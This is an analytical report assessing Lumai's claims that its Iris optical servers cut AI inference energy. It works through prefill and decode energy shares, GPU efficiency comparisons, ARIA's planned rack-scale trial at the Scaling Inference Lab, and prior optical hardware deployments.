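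The figures for 68,000 tokens are less reliable than the one for 5,000. Pizzini Cavagna's team reused measurements from an earlier study, and Krupp and colleagues list that study's prompts as only 64 to about 4,096 tokens long. In the team's formula, prefill energy grows in proportion to prompt length, but Krupp and colleagues measured faster growth. Without caching, prefill's real share at 68,000 tokens is therefore probably higher than 68%.

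The 13% with caching is probably too low as well. The formula assigns the 5,000 new tokens the same energy as a fresh 5,000-token prompt, but attention also compares each of them with the 63,000 cached tokens. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B, this roughly triples prefill's arithmetic, which would raise its share of the energy to about a third. The increase doesn't help Lumai much, since Iris probably runs attention electronically. Multiplication by the weights, the part best suited to the optics, would account for only about 9% of the request's energy.

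Caching matters so much because agents constantly reread their own history. *CacheWise* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that agents repeatedly reuse the beginnings of their prompts, and that these reused parts are large and keep growing. Its software reduces how often a server discards cached text by a factor of up to 2.6. Servers still run out of memory, however, and according to *AgentPerfBench* (2026), 40 simultaneous coding sessions are enough to exceed the 80 gigabytes on an H100. When a server discards a session's cache, it has to repeat the whole prefill, and a more efficient prefill server would then save a lot of energy.

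### How much a better prefill server could save

If f is prefill's share of the energy and k is how many times more efficient the new prefill server is, then:

```
new energy / old energy  =  (1 − f)  +  f / k
```

The first term is the energy for decode, which stays the same. The second is the reduced energy for prefill. With k = 10, the improvement Lumai reports for Nova:

| Prefill's share (f) | New energy | Saving | Gain in efficiency |
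|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 + 0.03 = 0.73 | 27% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 | 45% | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19 | 81% | 5.3 times |

The saving is always nine-tenths of f, so it reaches 90% only if prefill uses all the energy.

All the estimates above put f at about 80% or less. A tenfold improvement would save 72% for the 200,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer and 58% for the fresh 5,000-token prompt, but only 12% for the agent's cached prompt, if the published 13% is accurate.

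These savings assume that k applies to the whole server. According to *TokenPowerBench*, GPUs typically use over 60% of a server's energy, and processors, memory and other parts use the rest. If the GPUs used exactly 60%, and Iris did their work with a tenth of the energy but needed just as much for everything else, it would use 46% as much energy as the GPU server, and k would be only about 2.2. Lumai's phrase "compute per watt" could refer to the power used by the optical engine or by the whole server.

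A more efficient data centre might not use less power. Lumai argues in the September release that operators have a fixed supply of power and want to get as much inference as possible out of it. In *Light over silicon* it compares the AI industry to the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a technology as it becomes more efficient. If Lumai is right, operators would use the savings to answer more requests, and "90% less energy per request" would describe its goal better than "90% less power".

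### How Lumai could reach a 16-fold gain

A 16-fold gain means using a sixteenth of the original energy, or 6.25%. If decode's energy use stays the same, it can have been at most 6.25% of the original total, so prefill's share must have been at least 93.75%, even if the optical server uses no energy. If the server is 50 times as efficient as a GPU, prefill's share must have been almost 96%. If it is only ten times as efficient, a 16-fold gain is impossible, because even a job that was all prefill would gain only tenfold.

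The November claim must therefore be based on something other than Nova's test result. Lumai could be assuming a later, more efficient Iris server, a more efficient decode chip, or both. The claim's wording allows for a new decode chip, because Lumai compares Iris "paired with silicon for decode" with "silicon-only systems" without saying that both use the same silicon.

If the new decode chip is m times as efficient as the old one, the formula becomes:

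```
new energy / old energy  =  (1 − f) / m  +  f / k
```

Suppose prefill and decode each use half the energy, and both the optical server and the new decode chip are 16 times as efficient as what they replace:

| | Old decode chip | New decode chip |
|---|---|---|
| **GPU prefill** | 100 | 53 |
| **Optical prefill** | 53 | 6 |

Together, the optical server and the new decode chip reach a 16-fold gain, but the optics' share of it depends on the comparison. The optical server reduces the energy from 100 to 53 (47%) with the old decode chip, and from 53 to 6 (88%) if the new chip is already in place. If Lumai compared 100 with 6, its figure includes the decode chip's saving. With Nova's tenfold improvement, the decode chip in this example would have to be 40 times as efficient as the old one for the pair to reach a 16-fold gain.

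### The efficiency of GPUs now and in 2029

The meaning of "10 times more compute per watt" depends heavily on which GPU Lumai tested. The H100 figure of 0.018 joules per prompt token works out at about 0.86 TOPS/W. Nvidia rates Blackwell Ultra, its newer GPU, at 5,000 trillion 8-bit or 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, at up to 1,400 watts. The table leaves out the shortcut that skips zeros:

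| GPU | GPU's TOPS/W | Nova's TOPS/W, if ten times better |
|---|---|---|
| H100, estimate for Llama 3.1 8B prefill | 0.86 | 8.6 |
| H200, 8-bit maximum | 2.8 | 28 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 8-bit maximum | 3.6 | 36 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 4-bit maximum | 10.7 | 107 |

The last row would put Nova above the 100 TOPS/W that Lumai gives for its successors, so Lumai probably used an easier comparison. If Nova achieves 8.6 TOPS/W, it is about ten times as efficient as Lightmatter's photonic processor, but less efficient than Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit maximum. GPUs rarely reach their maximum in practice, which would make the comparison somewhat more favourable to Nova. Lumai describes its precision as equivalent to 4 or 8 bits, so both formats are relevant.

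Nvidia's marketing illustrates how much the choice of GPU matters in a comparison. Nvidia says its GB200 NVL72, a system of 72 linked GPUs, has 10 times the throughput per megawatt of the previous generation, Hopper, on models that use only part of their weights for each token. It claims up to 50 times for the newer GB300 NVL72, which uses Blackwell Ultra. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, so a system described as "ten times better than a GPU" could be a large advance by 2023 standards but ordinary by those of 2026.

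In the table, Blackwell Ultra's maximum arithmetic efficiency at 4 bits is only about four times the H200's at 8 bits. Most of the 50-fold gain must therefore come from elsewhere, probably from the links between the GPUs, the software and better use of memory, which help decode more than prefill. This could even make Lumai's product more useful, because prefill would account for more of the remaining energy use. If prefill uses 30% of the energy and decode becomes ten times as efficient, prefill's share rises to 81%.

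There is less information about silicon chips designed for prefill. In August 2026 Lumai described the prefill hardware in disaggregated systems as "improvised", meaning that operators run prefill on general-purpose chips. Nvidia announced a prefill chip, Rubin CPX, in September 2025. It performs up to 30,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, but Nvidia has given no official power figure. If it drew 1,000 watts, it would reach up to 30 TOPS/W. It is unclear whether any Rubin CPX chips are in service. Patel and Singh also mention two start-ups, d-Matrix and Etched, that design chips specifically for transformers.

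Tetra will have to compete with the chips of 2029. Patel and Singh note that the main manufacturers now release new accelerators about once a year. Anderson and colleagues cite a tenfold improvement in efficiency every seven years. If that rate continues from Blackwell Ultra in 2025, a GPU in 2029 would reach about 13 TOPS/W at 8 bits and 40 TOPS/W at 4 bits. Tetra, at 100 TOPS/W, would then use 87% less energy than that GPU for 8-bit arithmetic and 60% less for 4-bit.

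The 4-bit estimate may overstate Tetra's advantage. Nvidia rates its next GPU, Rubin, at 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for inference. At 2,000 watts that would be 25 TOPS/W, well above the trend. Nvidia says in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* that the Rubin platform will raise the efficiency of whole racks further. If efficiency improved at the same rate from 25 TOPS/W in 2026, it would reach 67 in 2029, and Tetra's saving at 4 bits would shrink to a third. However, these figures are for the GPU alone, while Tetra's should cover a complete 10-kilowatt deployment.

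### Lumai's case for long prompts and many users

Lumai answers most of these objections by saying that Iris isn't meant for every job. Lumai's *Why AI Inference Hardware Must Specialize* (2026) leaves decode to GPUs and argues that long prompts, which it calls the norm, make prefill the dominant cost. In SemiWiki's interview, Guo recommends Iris for long inputs, large volumes of tokens, recommendation systems and video processing. A service that reads thousands of new documents a day and writes a short summary of each would be close to an ideal use.

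*AgentPerfBench* supports part of this. To keep its arithmetic units busy, an H100-class GPU has to do about 290 operations for every byte it reads. The benchmark's coding-agent workload reached 2,409 operations per byte, and its chat workload reached 181. Arithmetic is therefore the bottleneck in agents' prefill, so a machine that does arithmetic efficiently would help. But this bottleneck came from multiplication by weights, and attention remained limited by memory.

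Lumai's argument about agents is weaker. The company says in its September release that a single request can trigger several model calls, each carrying the "accumulated context" of everything before it. That is true, but prefix caching lets a server avoid reprocessing that context. In the Copilot data, only about 7% of the median prompt was new. Agents would be a good market for Iris mainly when they read a lot of new material or when servers keep running out of room for the cache.

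Long prompts also have a drawback for Iris. They raise prefill's share of the total energy but, because of attention, leave the optics a smaller part of prefill to improve. If the optics make only the weight multiplication ten times as efficient, and energy follows arithmetic, the saving within prefill for Llama 3 8B would be:

| Length of prompt | Share of arithmetic that involves the weights | Saving within prefill |
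|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 98% | 88% |
| 10,000 tokens | 84% | 76% |
| 100,000 tokens | 35% | 32% |

Iris may therefore be best suited to a steady stream of new prompts of several thousand tokens each, from many users at once, rather than to the longest prompts. This assumes that Iris computes attention electronically. Burr includes attention's multiplications in the matrix multiplication that makes up "well over 90 percent" of a model's arithmetic, but doesn't say that Iris does all of them with light.

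The number of users an operator needs also depends on the type of model. According to Nvidia, virtually every leading model today is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of weights. The Llama 3 models that Nova runs use all their weights for every token. The Mistral model in Krupp's experiment uses about a twentieth of its weights per token, so in a 10,000-token prompt each weight is used for only about 500 tokens on average. By the earlier estimates, reading weights from memory would take about 54 femtojoules per multiply-add instead of 2.7, which is five times the energy used for conversion. An operator would need to process about 20 such prompts at once to bring the energy back down to about 2.7 femtojoules.

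## How the Scaling Inference Lab will test the servers

The Scaling Inference Lab will run AI models on Iris servers in a working data centre and compare them with commercial systems. This is the right kind of test for Lumai's claims because most of the doubts about Iris concern the electronics, memory and network around the optics. But ARIA does not seem to have published the details needed for a fair comparison, such as which GPU will be compared with Iris and what prompts both machines will process.

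### Why ARIA wants to test whole racks

An example with invented numbers shows how a good component can lose its advantage inside a complete system, as ARIA fears. A server draws 1,000 watts, 700 of them in its GPUs, and a new chip does the GPUs' work with 70 watts:

| | Power | Energy for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Old server | 1,000 W | 100 |
| New chip replaces the GPUs | 370 W | 37 |
| The new chip also needs 100 W of extra networking | 470 W | 47 |
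| The new chip spends half its time waiting for data | 470 W | 94 |

In the last row, the chip still draws a tenth of the GPUs' power, but the server saves only 6% because the job takes twice as long.

A component can also be more valuable as part of a system. A rack with a 10-kilowatt limit can power 10 of the old servers or 27 of the 370-watt ones. An operator who cannot get a bigger grid connection might care more about the 17 extra servers than about the electricity bill.

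ARIA also has a commercial reason. According to ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab*, large closed systems dominate the market for AI hardware, so a start-up with one new part has no open platform where it can show that the part works.

### From training costs to a test lab

*Moving Targets in AI*, by programme director Suraj Bramhavar (2025), explains that the programme's 1,000-fold target was originally for cutting the cost of training large models, partly because inference was already getting a lot of commercial attention. Two developments then made ARIA reconsider. OpenAI released models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which shifted some of the computing from training to inference. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed that better algorithms could get much more out of existing hardware.

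The first development helps Lumai only in part. It made inference more important, but a chain of reasoning consists of tokens that the model writes, so it mostly adds to decode, which Iris leaves to silicon chips.

ARIA asked its 12 research teams whether it should replace the cost target with a hardware measure such as operations per watt. They overwhelmingly preferred cost. According to Bramhavar, they reasoned that hardware specifications miss much of what a technology can do, and that cost, if all costs are counted, has the most influence on whether it leaves the laboratory. By that standard, Lumai's 100 TOPS/W would be limited evidence of its servers' value, even if the Lab confirmed it.

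The teams also wanted a reliable account of what commercial hardware costs to use. ARIA decided to fund a benchmarking team that would run a few leading models on the latest hardware, look for bottlenecks and publish its findings every quarter until autumn 2027. If the team has kept to this plan, the Lab already has a baseline that reflects current commercial hardware.

In September 2026 ARIA described the target more broadly, as a reduction in the cost of running large-scale AI, while on its programme page it applies the target to the cost of AI hardware. If Lumai's servers reduce the total cost of ownership to a tenth, as the company claims, that would be one of the three tenfold reductions needed for a 1,000-fold reduction.

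### The money and the operator

CommonAI (2026) announced the Lab on 26 February 2026. ARIA committed £50 million, including an initial grant of £16 million to CommonAI. In June the government promised at least £20 million more from the business department, bringing the total to about £70 million. The programme's budget of nearly £100 million probably includes ARIA's £50 million, since ARIA calls the Lab an expansion of the programme.

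CommonAI works like a club, according to Mishcon de Reya's *CommonAI democratising AI infrastructure through collaboration*. Start-ups, larger companies, academics and investors join as members and take part in the programmes that interest them. The Lab is one of these programmes, and ARIA, which funds it, is also a member. A sister company, CommonAI Compute Ltd, gives members access to GPUs.

The Lab's leadership is about to change because Bramhavar's fixed term at ARIA is nearing its end. ARIA is recruiting a director to set the Lab's operating model, long-term funding and governance, so some of the rules for Lumai's trial may not exist yet.

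### The four clusters

ARIA calls each rack a "structured pilot". Each one contains one unproven technology, and the Lab has to get the whole system working well enough for outside users to run AI models on it. The Lab then compares the system with what customers can already buy.

| Cluster | Partner | Technology | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quettaflop AI | Pipeline parallelism | Can cheap or old GPUs do useful inference together? |
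| 2 | Callosum | Heterogeneous orchestration | Can software divide the work well between different kinds of chip? |
| 3 | Oriole Networks | Nanosecond optical circuit switching | Can a new kind of network remove bottlenecks? |
| 4 | Lumai | Optical computing | Is computing with light worthwhile in a commercial data centre? |

Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers among several GPUs. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so each of eight GPUs could hold ten of them and pass its results to the next. For each token, a GPU passes on a list of 8,192 numbers, or about 16,000 bytes, which an ordinary network can carry easily. This doesn't get a single token through the model any faster, but it lets the GPUs work on eight groups of tokens at once.

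Cluster 2 may be useful to Lumai. An Iris installation also mixes different kinds of chip, so each request has to be sent to a suitable one. A 10,000-token contract might go to Iris, while a one-line question might run better on a GPU. Callosum's software is meant to make these decisions, although the two companies do not seem to have announced plans to work together.

Testing one new technology at a time makes it easier to tell what caused an improvement. Cluster 4 will still need some care, because using Iris for prefill also means running prefill and decode on separate machines, and that can change the energy use by itself. With invented figures:

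| Arrangement | Energy for the same work |
|---|---|
| GPUs do prefill and decode on the same machines | 100 |
| GPUs do prefill and decode on separate machines | 85 |
| Iris does prefill, and the same GPUs do decode | 50 |

The last row shows a saving of 50% over the first, but the optics account only for the drop from 85 to 50, which is 41%. If the Lab also installed a more efficient decode chip, it would have to separate that effect too. Lumai's 16-fold claim similarly combines the effect of the optics with the effects of other changes.

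### What ARIA has and has not announced about the trial

| | Announced | Apparently not public |
|---|---|---|
| Site | A Kao Data data centre | Which campus |
| Timetable | A new rack every six months | When Lumai's trial starts and how long it lasts |
| Workloads | Real models and real users | Which models, how long the prompts are, how many users |
| Metrics | Performance of the full system | How the Lab will measure energy, accuracy and cost |
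| Baseline | Existing commercial systems | Which GPU, number format and software |
| Publication | "Open benchmarks" | When results appear, and whether a partner can hold them back |

In October, about two weeks before the Lumai announcement, CommonAI chose the data centre operator Kao Data to host the Lab (Kao Data, 2026). The most likely site is Harlow, Essex, where Kao Data has a campus that it says houses the UK's largest cluster of advanced AI, academic research and life science computing.

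The six-month interval comes from an earlier version of ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab* and from the September article. ARIA has since removed it from the page, which may or may not mean the schedule has slipped. If the Lab built one rack at a time from its launch in February 2026, the fourth would be ready in early 2028, shortly before Lumai expects to release Iris Aura. If it built several at once, Iris Nova might start much sooner.

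CommonAI expects users from finance, healthcare, science and national infrastructure. IT Brief UK's *CommonAI wins GBP £16m grant for new AI inference lab* (2026) reports a focus on cost, efficiency and reliability. The workloads these users would run are still largely unclear. For example, Iris would suit a bank that used the Lab to summarise new documents, but not one that used it to run a customer chatbot.

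ARIA planned to build its benchmarking on existing frameworks such as MLPerf, a widely used set of tests for AI hardware. MLPerf's inference tests are open-source and peer-reviewed, and their designers aim to treat all types of hardware alike, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). The research firm SemiAnalysis argues in *About InferenceX* that fixed tests soon become obsolete and that competitors often submit software built specially for the tests. Its own benchmark covers fixed-length prompts and long, multi-turn coding sessions.

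Iris could look much better in one of those two kinds of test than in the other, even though both would be accurate. In the earlier estimates, a tenfold improvement in prefill saved 58% of the energy for a fresh 5,000-token prompt but only 12% for a coding agent's mostly cached prompt.

### What a rack can show that a demonstration cannot

Lumai's April demonstration showed that Nova can run two Llama models. With the server in a rack, the Lab can meter the power supply to measure all the power the server uses, including power for the memory, fans and idle electronics, which the most impressive laboratory figures left out.

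The Lab can also run the servers for months, whereas the longest stability test among the laboratory experiments lasted two hours. Over a longer period, heat, dust and vibration from other machines may shift the optics. The Lab would find out how often the servers need recalibrating and how much work they lose during recalibration.

With more than one server, the lab could give two Iris servers the same model and prompts and compare their accuracy, which would show how much each machine's own misalignments affect the results. A group of servers also has to send KV caches to the decode machines while new prompts keep arriving, which is when a network is most likely to become a bottleneck. CommonAI's engineers could also load a model that Lumai had not prepared, to see how much of Nova's performance depends on Lumai's tuning.

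Real users are good for testing reliability, but there may be too few of them to test efficiency. With a display that changes 10,000 times a second, the engine in the earlier estimate had to process about 240,000 tokens a second, or 48 prompts of 5,000 tokens, to keep its lasers busy half the time. A hundred users who each send one such prompt a minute would supply less than 4% of that load, so Iris would look much less efficient than in a busy commercial service. The Lab could solve this by replaying recorded requests at different rates, as long as it does the same on the GPUs.

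### What the trial cannot show

The trial will be least informative about the measure that ARIA's researchers care about most, which is cost. Lumai probably builds its early servers in small numbers, so their price will reveal little about the price of mass-produced ones. Electricity matters much less than this uncertainty. At 20p per kilowatt-hour, a server that draws 1,000 watts all year uses about £1,750 of electricity. If the server cost £200,000 and lasted five years, the purchase would add £40,000 a year, and if mass production reduced the price to £50,000, it would add £10,000. (These prices are only illustrations, since Lumai has not published one.)

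The Lab also can't measure how often Iris breaks down with only a few servers. If four ran for six months without a failure, the Lab would have two server-years of data. By the usual statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 breakdowns per server per year.

If the Lab installs Nova, the results will apply directly to that model and only indirectly to Tetra, the version due in 2029. Nova uses an FPGA and separate optical parts, which Lumai intends to replace. Tetra could still perform well if Nova does poorly, because the FPGA could be the cause. Strong results from Nova would make Tetra more plausible but could not confirm that it will reach 100 TOPS/W. The Lab could measure the power used by the optical engine and the electronics separately, which would make its findings more useful for predicting how later models will perform.

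Tests on one cluster can measure how much energy prefill uses for a particular mix of requests and how much of that energy Iris saves. Anyone who knows the mix of requests in a real data centre could then estimate the overall saving, but the tests alone cannot demonstrate a 90% cut in a data centre's power consumption.

### How independent the test will be

In the November release, which Photonics Online reprinted, ARIA's David Lewis promised that the Lab would test Lumai's technology "openly and independently". The Lab is independent of Lumai in that CommonAI runs it and ARIA pays for the integration and testing, but several of the organisations involved would benefit from a good result.

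ARIA praised Lumai before the Lab had tested anything. In a Lumai press release in April, Bramhavar said the company was "leading the charge" in showing that optical processors could provide an alternative to existing ones. The UK Government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) presents Lumai as a success story and says its approach is already "delivering improvements" over conventional silicon. The government also wants the Lab to reduce the risk for investors and to show new hardware to major AI companies. Good results would make the Lab a better showcase, but a proper test has to be able to produce bad ones. By December the government had also selected Iris servers for its AI Research Resource, apparently before the Lab had any results to publish.

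Partners have to match the Lab's support with money or engineering for developing their technology. This requirement discourages companies that are not serious, and the Lab could hardly run an unfamiliar optical computer without the manufacturer's help. But the requirement probably means Lumai's engineers will tune the Iris servers, so the comparison will be fair only if equally skilled people tune the GPUs.

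It is also unclear who will make the comparison. On the earlier version of its page, ARIA said that the company Sequrity.AI would provide software to optimise the first clusters and help ensure that the Lab compared them with the best commercial systems, so the company would have been partly judging its own work. ARIA no longer lists Sequrity.AI on the page and has not named a replacement. Anthemis and Cambridge AI Venture Partners, which launched CommonAI, are investors, so the Lab should disclose whether either has a stake in anything it tests.

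There are still reasons to expect honest results. ARIA chose a target so ambitious that many of its projects are likely to fail, and it has three other clusters if this one disappoints. Its researchers asked for better baselines because they distrusted commercial hype. The Lab seems unlikely to publish false numbers. Selective publication is a bigger risk, such as a report that covers long documents in detail and barely mentions chat.

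The Lab could reduce this risk by publishing its test plan, including the workloads and the baseline, before it switches the servers on. It could also bring in outside testers such as Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company that already measures the speed, cost and power use of data centre systems, from single servers to clusters, according to its *Testing inference at all system scales*. The Lab could open the servers to outside researchers too, as the US Department of Energy does with some of its testbeds. The department uses several types of testbed to find out which hardware gives its laboratories the best performance and energy efficiency, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*. It is looking for machines to suit its own work, so it has less reason than ARIA to want a particular supplier to succeed.

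### The measurements a convincing report would contain

| Measurement | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Energy per request for the whole system, including decode and networking | A saving in the optical engine may disappear in the rest of the system |
| Energy for prefill and decode separately | This shows how much the optics contributed |
| Waiting time and tokens per second at several levels of load | Iris may be efficient only when it is very busy |
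| Results for short, medium and very long prompts | Attention takes up more of the work as prompts get longer |
| Results for new prompts and for partly cached ones | Caching removes much of the work that Iris does best |
| Accuracy of the same model on Iris and on the GPUs | A machine that makes more mistakes is not doing the same job |
| Performance on a mixture-of-experts model | Most leading models use only some of their weights for each token |
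| Changes in speed and accuracy over several months, with all downtime | Optics can drift, and recalibration takes time |
| GPU model, number format and software used for the baseline | "Ten times better than a GPU" can mean very different things |
| Purchase price, staff time and the partner's contributions | ARIA's target concerns cost, and free engineering can hide some of it |

For the baseline, the Lab should use the most efficient GPU system on sale at the time of the test. It shouldn't choose the AMD GPUs that SiliconANGLE reports for Oriole's cluster just because they would be convenient. Using the same GPUs for decode in both systems would keep the comparison simple.

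The energy figures should come from meters, not the equipment's rated power. SemiAnalysis' *Public data API* tells users to keep measured power separate from estimates based on the power set aside for a system. If a GPU system is rated at 10 kilowatts but draws 6, and an Iris system does the same work in the same time with a measured 1.5, the real saving is 75%. Using the GPU system's rating would overstate the saving as 85%.

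## Optical hardware already running in data centres, and the claim of a world first

The French company LightOn put a free-space optical processor in a data centre in 2017, so Iris will not be the first. Lumai's claim of a "world first" is probably true in a narrower sense, because nobody else seems to have put optical servers in a commercial data centre to run language models with billions of weights. Most optical equipment in data centres carries data, and some companies that began with optical computing, including Lightmatter, now mainly sell data links. Their switch strongly suggests that customers want to buy data links, but it is only weak evidence about whether Iris works.

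### Optical processors installed before Iris

LightOn's processor first ran in a data centre in December 2017, according to *LightOn Photonic coprocessor integrated into European AI Supercomputer* (2021), a post on Nuit Blanche, the blog of LightOn's chief executive. The company worked with the cloud provider OVH, according to Clarke's *Startup integrates optical processing within data center*. In the processor, a laser shines on a micromirror display, which encodes the input as ones and zeros. The light then passes through a material that scatters it, and a camera records the resulting pattern.

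Every camera pixel receives a random mixture of light from all the mirrors, so the material in effect multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers. LightOn's co-founder Laurent Daudet gives the matrix's size as a million inputs by a million outputs in the slides for a talk, *Photonic computing for large-scale AI applications* (Daudet, 2025). Holding these trillion weights takes no energy, but nobody can choose them, so they cannot replace Llama's trained weights. They are useful for sorting and comparing data, because similar inputs produce similar patterns.

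A later version of LightOn's co-processor fitted into a standard rack and performed 1,500 trillion operations a second at 30 watts, according to Pires in *EU Announces World's First Integration of a Photonic Co-Processor in HPC*. LightOn therefore had 50 trillion operations a second per watt (TOPS/W) in 2021, half of what Lumai advertises for its planned servers.

LightOn (2021) announced that its processor had been installed in Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, and called this a "world-first integration" of a photonic computing device in high-performance computing. The German company Q.ANT made almost the same claim when it delivered a server to the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich in July 2025. insideHPC's *Q.ANT* (2025) describes the delivery as "marking the first integration of an analog photonic co-processor" into an operational supercomputing facility. The two claims seem to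 conflict, but Q.ANT may not have counted LightOn's installation as operational because it was a pilot.

Q.ANT's processor guides light through channels on a chip and can run trained models. In March 2026 the company installed a second-generation version at Leibniz and reported 50 times the throughput in matrix multiplication, 25 times the speed on ResNet-18, a small image-recognition model, and a sixth of the energy use for typical work. Q.ANT's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) gives the company's first-generation processor as the baseline for these gains. Electro Optics' *'World first' industry-ready photonic co-processor* instead gives "conventional electronics" as the baseline for the 50-fold and sixfold gains, which would be far more impressive. Q.ANT's version is more likely to be correct.

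Q.ANT also promises up to 90 times lower power consumption per workload. The Quantum Insider's *Leibniz Supercomputing Centre Computes With Light* (2025) gave the same figure for the first generation. If the first generation had achieved it, a second generation with a sixth of the energy use should reach a reduction of about 540 times. The 90-times figure is therefore probably a long-term projection, like Lumai's figures from before it had a product.

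By mid-2026 Q.ANT's hardware had also run an image generator and a recurrent neural network, which predicts sequences of data. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Q.ANT's Photonic Chip Achieves 30× Efficiency for Matrix Operations*, the company called this the first time complex, production-relevant AI workloads had run on its hardware. That was about a year after the first delivery to Leibniz, so "operational" in the 2025 announcement can't have meant much everyday AI work.

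In China, Lightelligence sells optical computing cards that fit into a server like a GPU. The current one multiplies by a 128 × 128 matrix with 8-bit output, according to Lightelligence's *PACE 2*. In the draft prospectus for its planned Hong Kong share sale, Lightelligence reports that most buyers use its optical computing products for research and trials, but it also sold 11.9 million yuan's worth (about $1.7 million) for commercial AI infrastructure in 2025.

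The company's much larger installation in Shanghai is a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *'Shanghai takes the lead'* (2026). GPUs do their arithmetic electronically, so the optics presumably connects them rather than doing the computing, despite the phrase "optical computing" in the headline.

Lightmatter, the main American case, published a picture in April 2025 of a rack with eight servers, each with room for eight of its photonic processors. The company did not report installing the rack in a customer's data centre.

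### Which version of the claim survives

| What would be first | Earlier example | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Any optical processor in a data centre | LightOn, 2017 | No |
| A free-space one | LightOn, 2017 | No |
| One with adjustable weights, in commercial use | Lightelligence, 2025 | No |
| A free-space one with adjustable weights | None known | Probably |
| One running language models with billions of weights | None known | Probably |
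| One at rack scale | Lightmatter's rack, 2025, apparently not at a customer's site | Unclear |

The language-model version is the most meaningful because it concerns what the machine can do. It is also consistent with Lumai's April 2026 claim that no optical system had run AI inference on this scale before (Electronics360, *Optical computing system runs billion-parameter LLMs in real time*, 2026). Lightelligence is leaving language models for its next card, PACE 3, and expects to give customers engineering samples of it in the first half of 2027.

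Daudet describes a LightOn experiment in which researchers trained a language model with a billion weights, using light to calculate part of the signal that corrects the weights. The method worked, but the model's performance was modest and training took ten times as long as on a GPU. The experiment used light for training, so it doesn't contradict a claim to a world first in inference.

"Rack scale" is harder to judge because it could mean a rack full of Iris servers or a few of them in a rack with other equipment. In the November release, which Photonics Online reprinted, ARIA's David Lewis uses the phrase for the planned test. Lightmatter had built a full rack by 2025, so Lumai could be first at this scale only if the definition requires a working installation in a data centre.

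Even the language-model version of the claim was a prediction on 3 November, because the Lab had not yet installed the servers. Nova had been available for evaluation since April. If a customer has already run one in its own data centre, the Lab is not the first place to have it, though Iris is still the first machine of its kind. An accurate version of the claim would be "the first publicly announced deployment of optical servers for large language models in a commercial data centre".

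### Oriole's and Lambda's optical networks

Oriole had already claimed a world first at the Lab in June 2026. Electro Optics' *Large-scale photonics-powered AI system is a world first for the UK* reported on Oriole's cluster with AMD, which Oriole presents as the first production-scale AI network to use only light. As with Lumai, the announcement came before the installation was complete. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Oriole Networks photonic networking platform to be integrated with AMD GPUs/CPUs* described the project as advancing toward deployment, with a wider rollout from 2027.

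An ordinary network switch turns incoming light into electrical signals, reads where the data should go, and turns it back into light. Oriole's network sets up a path in advance, so the light goes straight through. The path has to change quickly because the messages are short. When Llama 3 70B passes one token's 16,000 bytes from one GPU to another over a 400-gigabit link, the transfer takes about a third of a microsecond. Oriole's switch changes its path in nanoseconds, while a switch that moves mirrors typically takes milliseconds, thousands of times as long as the transfer itself.

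Oriole says its network can cut the time GPUs spend idle from 60% to less than 1%. Each GPU would then do about 2.5 times as much work. This gain probably applies only to jobs in which the GPUs spend most of their time waiting for one another, because a better network doesn't help a GPU that is waiting for its own memory.

Lambda, an American cloud company, has a much larger system. On 16 November 2026 it announced that it had connected more than 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Quebec with what Nvidia calls photonics switches. This was another world first, the first large-scale use of co-packaged optics, according to Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*. The chip that directs traffic in these switches is still electronic, but Nvidia has moved the parts that convert between electricity and light right next to it,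 which shortens the electrical path from inches to millimetres.

Lambda compared the switches with conventional ones, whose optical parts plug into the front panel:

| | Conventional optics | Co-packaged optics |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Same | Same |
| Delay within a rack | Baseline | 3.8% lower |
| Delay within a pod, the largest group tested | Baseline | 10.1% lower |
| Median temperature of the optics | 51°C | 36°C |

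Nvidia also claims up to 15 times higher reliability, without giving the number of failures behind the figure.

These gains are small next to the 90% that Lumai promises, yet Lambda installed the switches for more than 10,000 GPUs. One likely reason is the low risk. The GPUs do the same arithmetic as before, so the models give the same answers, whereas a buyer of Iris also has to check that the answers are still good enough.

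### Why companies moved from computing to data links

Lightelligence's accounts show the shift from optical computing to data links most clearly. The company grew out of its founder's research on computing with light, and in 2023 all its revenue came from optical computing. By 2025, 79.2% came from data links, according to both the accounts and Caixin Global's *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

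| Revenue, million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data links | 0 | 47.0 | 84.3 |
| Optical computing products | 4.6 | 3.0 | 20.2 |
| Optical computing services | 33.6 | 10.2 | 1.9 |

The company is still pursuing optical computing, and its sales of computing products grew almost sevenfold in 2025. But according to the prospectus, the Chinese market for optical links within tightly connected groups of GPUs was worth 5.7 billion yuan that year, about 90 times the 63.7 million yuan for optical computing products. The company expects links to bring in nearly all its revenue until 2027, and it doesn't expect optical and electronic computing to coexist on a large scale until after about 2035.

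Links are also easier to sell. They work with the chips a customer already owns, and demand for them rises with every GPU sold, while an optical processor has to replace GPUs for some work. Lightelligence names immature software as the main obstacle to its computing cards. Its links need little new software because they carry signals without processing them.

Lightmatter's performance figures were probably discouraging too. A full rack of 64 of its processors would perform about 4,200 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Two Blackwell Ultras would outperform that rack, since each is rated at 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or roughly half that at 16 bits. Lightmatter introduced its processor as research for the future and wrote that "Today, the problem to solve is interconnecting millions of chips". According to Patel and Singh, it had raised $850 million by October 2025, and its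 recent products are overwhelmingly for data links.

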